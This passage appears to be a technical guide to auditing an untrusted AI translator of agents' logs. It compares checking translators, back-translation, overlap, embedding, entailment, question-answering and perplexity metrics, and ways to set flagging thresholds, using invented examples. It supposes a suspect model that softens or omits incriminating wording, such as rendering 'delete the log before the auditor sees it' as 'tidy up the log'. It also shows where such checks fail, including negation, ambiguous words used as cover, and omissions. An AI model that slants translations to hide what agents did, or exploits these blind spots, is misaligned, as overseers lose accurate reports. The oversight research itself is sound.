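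Suppose the suspect model translates 1,000 passages and gets 20 wrong. (All the figures in this example are invented.) A translator from a distant family repeats only one of those errors, but it misreads 150 passages that the suspect model translated correctly. A close relative repeats ten of the errors and misreads only 20 of the other passages. If the comparer catches every difference in meaning, the audit produces these flags:

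| Checking translator | Misrenderings flagged | False alarms | Total flags |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Distant family, poor reader | 19 | 150 | 169 |
| Close family, good reader | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The distant translator finds nine more misrenderings but raises 139 more flags. The extra reviewing may be worthwhile for records of a security incident, but not for routine manuals. The benefit also depends on reviewers staying alert. If they see eight false alarms for every real one, they may start to dismiss flags without checking them carefully.

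The choice of checker also depends on the kind of fault the overseer wants to catch. A model related to the untrusted one can catch many of its careless mistakes if it reads the language well. But it is a poor check on slanted translation, because similar later training may have taught both models to soften the same sentences. An overseer who mainly worries about slant should accept an unrelated model that reads the language less well, provided it can tell "delete" from "tidy up".

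Two excellent translators may also be less separate than they look, even when they come from different model families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found more overlap between the errors of more accurate models. This doesn't make a weak translator the better choice, since accurate models make fewer errors.

The overseer can reasonably start by testing candidate translators on passages in the same language and on similar subjects that people have already translated. The overseer can then drop the candidates that make too many serious mistakes and choose the one least similar to the suspect model from the rest. With enough money, the overseer can use both a translator similar to the suspect model and a dissimilar one. A passage where both disagree with the suspect model would usually deserve attention before one where only the weaker translator does. Some passages have no competent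 outside translator and need a different approach.

### Translating the original again or translating the English back

The overseer can use a checking translator in two ways. In forward translation, it translates the German source text into English, and the comparer checks this against the suspect model's English. In back-translation, it translates the suspect model's English into German, and the comparer checks this against the source text. Using a separate model to translate back into German removes one weakness of back-translation, because the suspect model can't restore the original wording itself.

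But back-translation still misses some errors. The German word *Protokoll* can mean "log" or "minutes". If the agent meant a log and the suspect model writes "delete the minutes", a competent translator will probably turn "minutes" back into *Protokoll*, which matches the original. Forward translation is more likely to catch this error, because the checking translator can use the surrounding lines to choose "log". It will miss the error if the checking translator also chooses "minutes".

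Back-translation is better at exposing omissions and softened verbs. When "After the test, delete the log" is translated back into German, the clause about the auditor will be missing, and "tidy up" is unlikely to be translated back as *löschen* ("delete"). Forward translation should expose both faults too, if the checking translator reads the German correctly.

Back-translation also breaks the rule about hiding the suspect model's translation, because the checking translator has to read it. The final comparison is between two German texts, which the overseer can't read. If the original is in agents' shorthand, the checking translator would have to write shorthand, which is probably harder than reading it.

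Forward translation is therefore the better default. Back-translation is most useful as a second check on passages where an omission would be serious, or when the only available translator writes the source language well but tends to lose details when translating into English.

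## Comparing two renderings of the same passage

After the checking translator produces its own English version, the overseer must find where the two versions differ in meaning. A person can do this for a few pages, but thousands of passages require software. The available methods vary widely in which differences they detect.

An agent's log (also invented) contains the line *Die Sicherung wurde nicht entfernt.* The suspect model reverses the meaning by writing "The backup was removed", while the checking translator writes "The backup was not removed". Two other versions are useful for testing the comparison methods. "Nobody deleted the safety copy" is faithful but shares almost no words with the checking translator's version. "The fuse was not removed" may also be right, because *Sicherung* can mean either a fuse or a backup, and only the surrounding lines can show which the agent meant.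 A good method would rate the suspect model's version as far from the checking translator's and the "safety copy" version as close to it. It would flag the "fuse" version for a check against the context.

Some methods compare only the two English texts. Others judge each English text against the German, so they need a model that reads German, and that model's misreadings can affect the result.

### Word overlap

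The simplest method counts shared words. Software splits both renderings into words and computes two numbers. Precision, *P*, is the share of the suspect model's words that also occur in the checking translator's version. Recall, *R*, is the share of the checking translator's words that also occur in the suspect model's version. The usual way to combine them is

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

which runs from 0 for no shared words to 1 for the same words. All four of the suspect model's words occur in the checking translator's version, so *P* is 1. Four of the checking translator's five words occur in the suspect model's, so *R* is 0.8 and F1 is 0.89.

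| Compared with "The backup was not removed" | Word-overlap F1 | Meaning |
|---|---:|---|
| "The backup was removed" | 0.89 | Reversed |
| "The fuse was not removed" | 0.80 | Depends on context |
| "Nobody deleted the safety copy" | 0.20 | Same |

This order is wrong, and counting pairs of neighbouring words, roughly as the older translation metric BLEU does, does not correct it. That method lowers the suspect model's score to 0.57 and the faithful paraphrase's score to zero.

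Overlap methods, which score a translation by how much text it shares with a reference translation, did well in a large recent test. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) with 48 scoring methods and 16 language pairs. Human annotators rated translations from about 20 systems per language pair, and the organisers measured how often each method ranked translations of the same passage as the annotators had. chrF, which counts shared runs of characters, had an average agreement of 0.554 when it could compare each translation with a professional translator's version. GPT-4.1, which worked without the professional version, reached 0.489.

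These figures measure agreement on general quality. Because the annotators marked down clumsy sentences as well as false ones, a method can match their judgments fairly often and still miss a dropped "not". The overlap methods also needed good professional translations. In language pairs where those were poor, chrF's agreement with annotators about which *systems* were better was 0.15 lower on average. An audit uses the checking translator's English instead of a professional translation, so mistakes in it would similarly make the comparison less reliable. None of the 16 pairs involved translation into English, which is the direction an English-speaking overseer needs.

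### Sentence embeddings

An encoder model can turn each rendering into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Developers train the encoder so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Software then compares the lists *a* and *b* by the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

A value near 1 means that the lists point in almost the same direction.

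This should score "Nobody deleted the safety copy" much more fairly, because an encoder learns that "deleted" and "removed" appear in similar contexts. Unfortunately, a sentence and its negation also tend to have close embeddings. In this example, both are about removing a backup, and they differ by one common word. The fuse version could easily end up further away than the reversed one, since fuses and backups belong to different subjects. Encoders vary, so an overseer should test one on pairs that differ only by a "not" before using it.

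BERTScore matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and combines the similarities. At WMT25 it scored 0.553 for ranking translations of the same passage, and YiSi-1, a similar method, had the top score of 0.558. Both depended on good professional translations about as much as chrF did. Participants contributed four sets of deliberately difficult cases, but none tested negation, so we can infer little from the results about the backup example.

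### Quality scores that need no reference

Quality estimation methods evaluate a translation directly against its source. They take the German sentence and one English rendering, and usually output a single number that predicts how a human annotator would rate the translation. Developers train most of them on past ratings. In an audit, the overseer would score both renderings and compare the scores.

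For the log line, a good quality estimator should mark down "The backup was removed" because nothing in it corresponds to *nicht*. The lower score would also suggest which rendering is wrong, which comparing the two English texts cannot do. But equal scores don't show that two renderings agree. Without context, "backup" and "fuse" are both sound translations of *Sicherung*, so both versions may score well. Two bad translations with different errors can also get the same score.

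COMETKiwi, a well-known method of this kind, scored 0.484 in the same WMT25 ranking test. The organisers' control, which was given only the translation and never the source, scored 0.494. So a method could predict much of the annotators' ranking from how the translation read, without checking whether it was faithful. That is discouraging for an overseer, who most needs to catch mistranslations written in good English.

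One set of difficult cases, CoDrift, contained translations that started out faithful but then became fluent, irrelevant text. COMETKiwi and other popular methods often gave these high scores. Another set covered African languages, where scores mostly agreed only weakly with human ratings. The correlation fell to about 0.1 for translations between Portuguese and Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine translation metrics and found that they were biased across languages, so a score that indicates a poor translation in German might be normal in Korean.

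Developers sometimes train translation systems to score well on these metrics, which makes the scores less informative. When Lavie and colleagues excluded systems that might have been trained this way, the agreement between COMET-22, a related metric, and human rankings of systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770. They warn developers against judging a system with a metric used in any part of its training. An overseer rarely knows which metrics were used to train the suspect model, and so has reason to be somewhat suspicious of a high score on a popular one.

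Polycand-2, a WMT25 entry, came closer to the audit's design because it reads two other systems' translations of the same passage alongside the one it is scoring. It reached 0.506, slightly better than COMETKiwi, but the extra translations may not explain the gain because the two methods also differ in their training data.

### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. An entailment classifier takes two texts and labels the relation as entailment, contradiction or neither. The overseer runs it twice, once from the suspect model's version to the checking translator's and once the other way. There are four main outcomes:

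- If each version entails the other, they have the same content.
- If the entailment holds in only one direction, one version contains something that the other lacks.
- If the versions contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong.
- If there is neither entailment nor contradiction, the versions make different claims that could both be true.

"The backup was removed" contradicts "The backup was not removed", so the method gives the result the overseer wants. The fuse version falls under the last outcome, since a fuse and a backup can both stay in place. This method is useful because, unlike the others, it separates a reversal from a possible double meaning. It can't show that the double meaning is innocent, though, because a model hiding something about a backup could also write "fuse".

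In the safety copy example, a careful classifier might accept that if nobody removed the backup, nobody deleted it, but not the reverse, because someone could have moved the backup without deleting it. The overseer would then get a mild warning about a translation that most readers would accept. Classifiers are also likely to struggle with long passages in which only one sentence differs, so it makes sense to compare one or two sentences at a time.

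There is little evidence for this method. *ASKQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) used an entailment classifier in one direction, to discard facts that a model had wrongly drawn from a sentence. The classifier kept an average of 3.08 out of 3.61 facts per sentence. That task differs from comparing two translations, so the result doesn't show how many mistranslations a two-way test would catch. The method still seems worth trying early for short passages, because it takes little compute and its labels correspond to differences that an overseer cares about.

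### A language model that marks errors

A language model can also explain what is wrong. The overseer gives it the German text, one rendering and a description of what counts as an error, and it returns a list of faulty phrases, usually with a severity and a short reason. For the log line, it might mark "was removed" as a severe error and note that the German is negative. A reviewer can check that much faster than a bare score. The overseer could also show the model both English versions without labels and ask where they differ in meaning. In both cases, the checking model should come from outside the suspect model's family.

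These models miss errors and also mark harmless phrases. The WMT25 organisers compared the marked phrases with those of human annotators, character by character, and gave half credit when a method got the severity wrong. The best entry averaged an F1 of 13.5%. A second set of human annotators averaged 47.5% on the 14 language pairs they covered. The measure is strict, and people don't always agree on which phrases to mark either. For translations from English into Japanese, the second annotators reached only 12%. An overseer who mainly wants to know whether a sentence is wrong doesn't need the exact boundaries of the error.

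Newer systems look much better. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, had professional linguists mark errors in 600 English–Russian translations, with three linguists for each one. They then measured how many of the severe errors each method found, and how many of the errors that a method called severe matched a severe error the linguists had marked:

| Who or what marked the errors | Severe errors found | Severe marks that were right |
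|---|---:|---:|
| ORBIT, combining three models | 82.0% | 70.6% |
| ORBIT, one request to GPT-5.4 | 74.7% | 63.5% |
| A third expert linguist | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with an older standard prompt | 45.0% | 51.0% |
| Ordinary WMT annotators | 26.6% | 62.8% |

ORBIT is the team's own system, and most of the team works at the technology company Yandex, so an independent test would be welcome. The table counts severe errors of any kind, which can include very bad Russian as well as changed meaning. Still, GPT-5.4 found far more severe errors with ORBIT's instructions and examples than with the older prompt, so an overseer shouldn't judge the method by one quick attempt. The examples must also be good. GPT-5.2's overall F1 was 39.3% with no examples and fell to 37.0% when Popov and colleagues gave it examples from WMT annotations.

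The list of error types in the prompt matters too. *Rubric-as-Experts* (2026) warns that a narrow list can miss real errors, while a very broad one often adds false ones. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, ask about accuracy and fluency in separate requests, and show the model the source only when asking about accuracy. An overseer could narrow the list by keeping only the accuracy request, which should remove most complaints about awkward English.

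Kim and colleagues could not report their system's accuracy because the organisers had not yet released the human ratings. WMT (2026) has scheduled its conference for 28–29 October, so the WMT25 figures remain the most recent full set.

### Yes-or-no verdicts on critical errors

Most of the numbers so far concern general quality. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) tested whether models can detect major errors, which is closer to what an audit needs. Each model was given an English sentence and its German translation and asked whether the translation had a major error, such as a shift in meaning or an omission, or was accurate apart from minor flaws.

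They scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and around 0 for guesses. With TP and TN for the correct "error" and "no error" verdicts, and FP and FN for the wrong ones, it is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

Plain accuracy would be misleading here. In the WMT-22 test set, only 951 of 17,280 translations had a critical error, so a model that always output "no error" would be correct 94% of the time.

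| Model | WMT-21 | WMT-22 | SynCED-EnDe 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, short instruction only | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B, short instruction only | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| XLM-R-large, an older encoder | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini, after training on the task | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The results depend heavily on the test set. SynCED-EnDe contains artificial errors that people have checked, and GPT-4o was nearly perfect on it. Chopra and colleagues describe the errors in WMT-21 as subtler, and no model did well on it. A suspect model that misleads on purpose would presumably make subtle changes, so the WMT-21 column is probably the better guide to what an overseer should expect.

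The high scores after training also call for caution, because the team trained GPT-4o-mini on about 170,000 translation pairs from the same three collections that supplied the test sentences. An overseer is unlikely to have even thousands of labelled examples of the suspect model's errors. The paper concludes that large language models outperform encoders, but without training on the task, none of the large models matched XLM-R on WMT-21 or WMT-22. The study also covers only English-to-German translation, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

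### Questions answered from each version

If two renderings have the same meaning, a reader should be able to answer the same questions from both. AskQE turns this idea into an automatic check. Ki and colleagues designed it for an English speaker who wants to know whether a French translation of an English text is safe to send:

1. A model lists the separate facts in the English source, and an entailment classifier discards facts that the source does not support.
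2. Another model writes questions about the source, using those facts as a guide.
3. The same model answers each question from the source.
4. Google Translate turns the French back into English, and the model answers the questions again from that text.
5. Software measures how similar each pair of answers is and averages the results.

With *N* questions, the score is

AskQE = (1/*N*) Σ similarity(answer from source, answer from back-translation).

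To test AskQE, Ki and colleagues had GPT-4o insert errors into translations of COVID-19 texts in five languages. Some changes were minor, such as a misspelling or a synonym, and others were critical because they omitted, added or altered meaning. The average word-overlap F1 between answers was 0.815 after spelling errors and 0.496 after altered meanings. These errors were artificial, but on real errors in biomedical translations, AskQE scores also led to better simulated decisions to accept or reject a translation than other quality scores did.

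The audit can drop the back-translation in step 4, because both renderings are already in English. This also removes the risk that back-translation will hide errors. Ki and colleagues expect a good back-translation to add errors rather than hide them, but Oksanen's tuned model hid errors that he had planted. In the audit, a model would write questions from the checking translator's version and answer them from each rendering.

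For the backup, the questions and answers might look like this:

| Question | Checking translator's version | Suspect model's version | Word-overlap F1 |
|---|---|---|---:|
| What does the line concern? | The backup | The backup | 1.00 |
| What happened to the backup? | It was not removed | It was removed | 0.86 |
| Was the backup removed? | No | Yes | 0.00 |

The average is 0.62, so a flat contradiction gets a middling score. The second question also has the same weakness as word overlap, because the two answers share nearly all their words. It would be better to use the lowest score, or to have an entailment classifier compare the answers. "Nobody deleted the safety copy" would score well on the last question, where the answer is a plain "no".

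The wording of the questions also matters. Because "What was not removed?" implies that something stayed in place, a model reading the suspect model's version might answer "the backup", which hides the reversal. The method also can't detect an alteration that no question covers.

*Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method, TREQA, in which the model that writes the questions can see all the candidate translations and ask about the points where they differ. This is attractive for an audit because the overseer already has two versions and wants to know how they differ. But a model that has seen the candidates may take its answers from them, so Fernandes and colleagues discard those answers and have a model answer again from the source or a professional translation.

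One test of TREQA measured how often it preferred the same literary translations as experts. Without professional translations to compare against, GPT-4o picked the experts' choice 43.9% of the time when it wrote questions without seeing the candidate translations, and 56.7% when it saw them. For Qwen2.5-72B, seeing the candidates lowered agreement from 57.8% to 46.7%. Guessing would give about 50%, so none of these results is strong. The test also concerned general quality, and a preference between two versions of a novel may have little to do with whether either one reverses a fact. Asking about the differences between translations still seems right for an audit, but these results don't establish that it works.

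### A second model's surprise

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The overseer can use this without asking the model to write anything. The model reads the German source followed by the suspect model's English, and software records the probability it gave to each token of the English. If the probabilities are low, the second model would not have expected that translation. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* defines cross-model perplexity, or CMP, as

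CMP = exp[−(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(token *t* | source and earlier tokens)],

where *T* is the number of tokens in the rendering. The lowest possible value is 1, and higher values mean more surprise.

Suppose each word is one token, and the second model gives these probabilities (which are invented):

| Rendering | Probability of each word | CMP |
|---|---|---:|
| "The backup was not removed" | 0.6, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 | 1.5 |
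| "The backup was removed" | 0.6, 0.5, 0.8, 0.02, | 3.8 |
| "Nobody deleted the safety copy" | 0.01, 0.2, 0.7, 0.05, 0.6 | 7.5 |

Because the source contains *nicht*, the model gives "not" a high probability and "removed" a low one at that point, so the reversed version scores worse than the correct one. But the faithful paraphrase scores worst, because few translators would begin with "Nobody". The measure penalizes unusual wording as well as wrong meaning. The fuse version's score would depend on the surrounding lines, if the model is given them.

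Averaging over a long passage can also hide a single surprising token. If a rendering has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.7 each, and one of them drops to 0.02, CMP rises only from 1.43 to 1.48. An overseer should therefore look at the most surprising tokens as well as the average.

The method takes little compute because it needs only one pass through the second model, but it requires access to token probabilities. On a test of factual knowledge, CMP gave a wrong answer a higher score than a right one 73% of the time on average, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty and 50% for guessing. On school mathematics, selected pairs of models reached about 65–70%. Asking the second model whether an answer was correct worked much less well.

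None of these tests involved translation. The nearest evidence is a WMT25 entry called UvA-MT, which scored translations by how probable they were under a version of the Gemma 3 model. It reached 0.464 in ranking translations of the same passage, below the control that had no access to the source. It also gave very different scores to translations that differed only in a worker's gender, which suggests that familiar phrasing raised its scores. CMP therefore looks like a useful extra signal for an audit because it takes little compute, but a poor choice as the only signal.

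### Omissions

A translation can leave something out and still be fluent and correct in every remaining word, so several of the methods above can easily miss an omission. In the earlier German note, the full translation was "After the test, delete the log before the auditor sees it", and one mistranslation stopped at "delete the log". A second model would assign a high probability to nearly every word of the short version. It would assign a low probability only to the sentence ending early, and CMP includes that probability only if the software counts the full stop or end marker.

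Methods that mark faulty phrases in a translation have difficulty with omissions, because there is no phrase to mark. *Rubric-as-Experts*, for example, requires each marked phrase to come from the translation itself. Kim and colleagues mark omissions in the source instead, and one WMT25 entry had its model insert an empty tag in the translation where something was missing. An overseer's prompt should ask separately for source content that is missing from the translation.

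Even word overlap can help here if the overseer looks at precision and recall separately. The shortened note has a precision of 1, since all six of its words occur in the full version. Its recall is only 0.55, because the full version has eleven words. F1 combines these into a single score of 0.71, which hides the gap between them. High precision with low recall suggests an omission, although a concise translation sometimes produces the same pattern.

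Entailment gives a clearer sign. The full note entails the short one, but the short one doesn't entail the part about the auditor. If the overseer compares the versions by asking questions, the questions have to come from the checking translator's version or the source. A model that writes questions from the shortened version won't write one about the auditor, so the two versions will seem to agree. Ki and colleagues counted omissions among their critical errors, and AskQE scored these lower than minor errors.

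For longer texts, software can first match each sentence of the translation with the source. SEGALE-QE, another WMT25 entry, does this, gives unmatched sentences the worst possible score, and then averages the scores over the text. One missing sentence in a long report may barely change the average, so an overseer should list the unmatched sentences individually. Sentence matching catches missing sentences but not missing clauses. Kim and colleagues note that a language model also skips less of a long text when the sentences are laid out separately.

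## Deciding which disagreements to flag

The overseer has to weigh the differences that a comparison finds in each passage to get a disagreement score, then choose the threshold for flagging a passage. Nobody seems to have tuned such a score for an untrusted translator, so the evidence comes from grading ordinary translations and from one audit of translated Buddhist scripture.

### From a list of differences to one score

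Professional evaluators often score translations with a framework called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). They mark each error, give it a type (such as omission or awkward style) and a severity, and total the penalty points. Castaldo, Staiano and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Under Pressure*, used MQM to grade English translations of Italian emergency messages, with 0 points for a trivial error, 1 for a minor one, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one.

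These weights are a convention. One critical error costs as much as 25 minor ones on that scale, 30 in *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024), from the European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation, and 100 on the Japanese industry scale in *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025). Each type of error can have a weight too, which *Preliminary Stage*, a guide to MQM, sets to 1 by default. The total for a passage is then

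penalty = Σ (number of errors × severity weight × type weight).

In an audit, the points measure the difference between two renderings, not the errors in one of them. For the German note, the suspect model wrote "After the test, tidy up the log ahead of the audit" and the checking translator wrote "After the test, delete the log before the auditor sees it". The change from "delete" to "tidy up" is critical and adds 25 points. The suspect model also left out that the auditor would see the log, which is at least major and adds 5, for a total of 30. If the suspect model had written "Once the test is over, erase the log before the auditor sees it", the differences would be trivial and the score 0.

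An overseer mostly wants to know what happened, so omissions and differences in negation, quantities or who did something should count far more than differences in style. *From Outliers to Errors* (Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso, 2026) similarly counts an error as major if a reader would misunderstand who did what, whether the text affirmed or denied something, what number it gave or how its clauses relate. Differences in style can have a type weight of 0, but a difference in tone should keep some weight when it concerns blame, harm or concealment, because softened wording often looks like a matter of style.

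Counting errors against a strict list can penalize harmless changes. Castaldo and colleagues trained a model to write simple English for people who know little of the language. Annotators marked 213 errors in its translations, but only 56 in translations from a version without that training. However, 161 of the 213 were minor, and the annotators still found most of the translations acceptable. They also disagreed about whether a simplified sentence had omitted something or only stated it more vaguely. An audit can give both faults the same weight, so that the flag doesn't depend on which label the comparer picks. Kim and colleagues discard the mildest terminology inconsistencies that their system reports, because many are just the target language's normal case and gender endings.

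Dividing by length, as many MQM scores do, is a bad idea here. The formula in *LQM* (2026) is

score = max(0, 100 × (1 − penalty / number of words)),

where higher is better. A 500-word report with one critical error scores 95, while a ten-word line with one minor error scores 90. An overseer who reviewed the lowest scores first would read the clumsy line before the report with a reversed fact. It is safer to leave out the division and to flag any passage with a critical difference, whatever its total.

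The overseer should save the list of differences as well as the score. *TermJudge* (2026) describes a terminology metric that uses weights of 1, 3 and 4, partly to keep a few critical errors from dominating a document's score. In an audit, a few critical errors should be able to dominate the score, but the paper's test of its weights is still worth copying. The judging models' labels were on file, so recalculating the scores under 4,096 weightings took no further model calls. An overseer could do the same with the saved list to see which flags depend on the choice of weights.

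### Setting the threshold against trusted translators

Two good translators rarely produce the same English from the same German, so the overseer needs to know how much they normally differ before setting a threshold. To measure this, the overseer can take a few hundred passages of the same kind, get translations from already trusted translators, and score these against the checking translator's versions with the same comparer. If the overseer sets the threshold at the score that only 5% of these pairs exceed, about 5% of sound passages should be flagged in the real audit. A person should read the highest-scoring pairs before the threshold is set, because trusted translators and the checker both make mistakes, and real errors would push the threshold too high.

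The sample has to be fairly large. With 200 pairs, the threshold depends on the ten highest scores, and the true rate of false alarms could easily be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Over ten thousand passages, that means anywhere from about 300 to 800 unnecessary reviews.

A threshold that works for German may be wrong for Lao. To build *XQ-MEval*, GPT-4o planted major errors in professional translations from English into nine languages, and native speakers removed the unsuitable ones. Translations with the same number of errors should have received similar scores in every language. With one error per sentence, the scores from xCOMET, a widely used metric, had a standard deviation across languages equal to 10% of their mean. With five errors it was 29%. The proposed remedy is to rescale each score within its own language,

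*z* = (score − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation for that language. This brought the metrics slightly closer to the known number of errors. In an audit, *μ* and *σ* would come from the trusted translators' disagreement scores.

The type of text can affect translation quality scores even more than the language does. In *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) ran a version of xCOMET on five sets of test questions that DeepL had translated into 20 languages. The median score for each language was 0.97 or 0.98 on short science questions, but only between 0.42 and 0.65 on long continuations of everyday scenes. Longer passages also tended to score lower within each set. Part of the gap probably reflects worse translations, because a separate check found more mistranslations in the everyday scenes. An overseer who set one threshold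 for both kinds of text would still flag far too many passages of one or too few of the other, so agents' short status lines and long plans should have separate baselines.

For some languages, even good translations get poor scores. Ibrahim, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data*, used nine quality estimators to score professional translations in 41,412 combinations of source and target language. In 18.3% of the combinations, even the highest-scoring estimator averaged below 0.5 out of 1. The estimators also gave higher scores when they supported only the target language than when they supported only the source. In an audit of translations into English, an estimator that handles the source language poorly could therefore still give high scores.

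Ibrahim and colleagues tested only good translations, so their results can't show whether the estimators would give bad ones lower scores. A baseline of good translations has the same limitation, because it measures false alarms but not how many mistranslations the check will catch. To measure the catch rate, the overseer can plant errors in some of the trusted translations, such as a dropped "not" or a changed name, and count how many of the altered translations pass the threshold.

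The comparer also adds noise. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model judging the same items more than once changed its verdict on 16.2% of them, even at the setting meant to make its output most repeatable. The items were pieces of database code that another model had converted, so the rate for English sentences may well differ. Running the comparer twice on the baseline passages would show how many flags are due to chance.

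### What the threshold yields on 10,000 passages

Suppose the suspect model has translated 10,000 passages and misrendered 100 of them. (These figures are invented.) Tests with planted errors suggest that the check flags 72% of misrenderings, and the overseer has set the threshold so that it also flags 5% of sound passages:

- 72 of the 100 misrenderings get a flag.
- 495 of the 9,900 sound passages get one too.
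- The total is 567 flags, of which 72, or 12.7%, are real.

Although the check looks accurate, a reviewer would read about seven sound passages for every misrendered one it flagged, because there are 99 sound passages for every bad one overall. If the suspect model had misrendered 1,000 passages, the same check would raise 1,170 flags, and 62% would be real. A low share of real flags may therefore mean that the suspect model translates well, not that the check is broken.

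Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but also miss more mistranslations. How far to raise it depends on how many flagged disagreements the overseer can have reviewed.

### An audit of translations from Pali

The closest thing to a trial of this step is a study by Metzger and colleagues, who used scores and a threshold on a real set of translations. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 translate 1,700 passages from the Pali Canon, the scripture of Theravada Buddhism. Every passage had three well-known English translations by Buddhist monks. Because the monks differ in style and sometimes in interpretation, the researchers treated their versions as a range of acceptable renderings.

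An encoder model turned every English version into an embedding. With *c* for the model's translation, *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ for the monks' versions, and *m* for the average of those three, the disagreement score is

drift = |*c* − *m*| / average of |*rᵢ* − *m*|.

A drift of 1 means the model's translation is about as far from the centre as the monks' versions are on average. Dividing by the monks' spread sets a separate baseline for each passage, so when their versions of a verse differ widely, the model's translation can be farther from the centre for the same drift. The formula fails when the human versions are nearly identical, because the divisor is close to zero. Metzger and colleagues removed such passages in advance.

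They set the threshold at 1.5, which 1,203 of the 6,800 translations exceeded. Three models from other families (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview) then judged each of these using the Pali and the monks' versions, without knowing which model had written the translation. A verdict needed two of the three votes. The panel found 169 major errors and 169 minor ones, and accepted the other 865 as valid.

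| Drift | Translations judged | Valid | Minor error | Major error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5–2.0 | 726 | 79.9% | 12.3% | 7.9% |
| 2.0–3.0 | 353 | 68.6% | 17.8% | 13.6% |
| Above 3.0 | 124 | 34.7% | 13.7% | 51.6% |

Drift was useful for choosing which translations to read first, but it was a poor way to judge any single translation. In one verse, Māra's daughters promise their father that they will tie up the man who troubles him. Some models mistranslated this as a promise to tie up Māra himself. One translation with this error had a drift of 2.48, while a sound but compressed translation of another verse had a drift of 4.67.

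The panel's verdicts are also uncertain. One of the authors, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 300 translations and judged 15 to be major errors. The panel identified 10 of those 15. Both the judges and the author could see each translation's drift score, so some of the link between drift and errors may come from the score influencing the verdicts.

Grok made 116 of the 169 major errors, including 48 omissions or truncations. Claude made 26, Gemini 18 and GPT-5.5 nine. The errors were mostly specific to one model, which is encouraging for an audit. Of the 150 passages where the panel found a major error, 132 had one in a single model's translation, 17 in two models' translations, one in three, and none in all four.

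But 322 of the 600 translations of the 150 passages fell below the drift threshold, so the panel never judged them. For some of the 132 errors that look specific to one model, another model may also have mistranslated the same passage. The author's labels allow a rough estimate of how many major errors the panel didn't see. Of 200 labeled translations below the threshold, three (1.5%) had major errors. At that rate, the 322 would contain about five. The true number could be higher, because at least one model had already mistranslated each of these passages.

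If the same rate held for all 5,597 unjudged translations, they would contain about 84 more major errors, about half the number the panel found, though this is a loose extrapolation from three cases. The missed errors are probably the worst kind for an overseer, because embeddings handle negation poorly and a one-word reversal could easily stay below the threshold.

An overseer will rarely have three human translations of an agent's log. Several checking translators could replace the monks, but they might all misread the log in the same way. If they did, the centre would move towards the error, and a correct translation would have a higher drift.

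### Any disagreement or a majority

An overseer with several checking translators needs a rule for combining them. One option is to flag a passage if any of them disagrees with the suspect model. Another is to flag it only if most of them do. Here is how the two rules compare on the 10,000 passages, assuming that three checkers each perform as before and make their mistakes independently:

| Rule | Misrenderings flagged | False alarms | Total flags | Share real |
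|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One checker | 72 | 495 | 567 | 12.7% |
| Any of three | 98 | 1,412 | 1,510 | 6.5% |
| At least two of three | 81 | 72 | 153 | 53% |

The majority rule looks excellent here mostly because of the assumption that checkers err independently. An ambiguous sentence tends to trouble every translator, so real checkers would raise many of the same false alarms, and a majority vote would remove fewer of them. Checkers also miss some of the same errors. If only one of the three reads a rare idiom correctly, the other two outvote it and the error is missed.

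The Pali study shows this on a small scale. Qwen alone caught 11 of the 15 major errors the author had labelled, one more than the three-judge vote. For errors of any severity, DeepSeek alone found 64% and the vote found 51%, though DeepSeek also raised more false alarms. Averaging scores has a similar drawback. When Ibrahim and colleagues averaged their nine quality estimators, the weak ones pulled the average score for professional translations well below the best single estimator's score.

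A sensible compromise is to set the threshold by severity. The overseer flags a critical difference, such as a reversed negation, if one checker reports it, and a lesser difference only if at least two do. In a small audit, it is practical to flag everything that any checker disputes. The overseer should use either rule only to choose which passages go to review, because the version that most models prefer may still be wrong.

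### Defects in the source text

Translators sometimes disagree because the original contains an error. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an English science question that says "terrestrial plants" where the writer must have meant "planets". The German translation kept the error as *Pflanzen* ("plants"). Another translator might have corrected it to *Planeten* without noting the change, and a comparer would then report a serious difference even though both translators had read the English correctly.

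In that study, professional linguists marked errors in 225 translated test items. About 8% of the phrases they marked coincided with an oddity in the English original, compared with 14% for Mistral-Large, which did the same task. The test items were published exam questions, and agents' logs are likely to contain many more typos, cut-off lines and undefined abbreviations.

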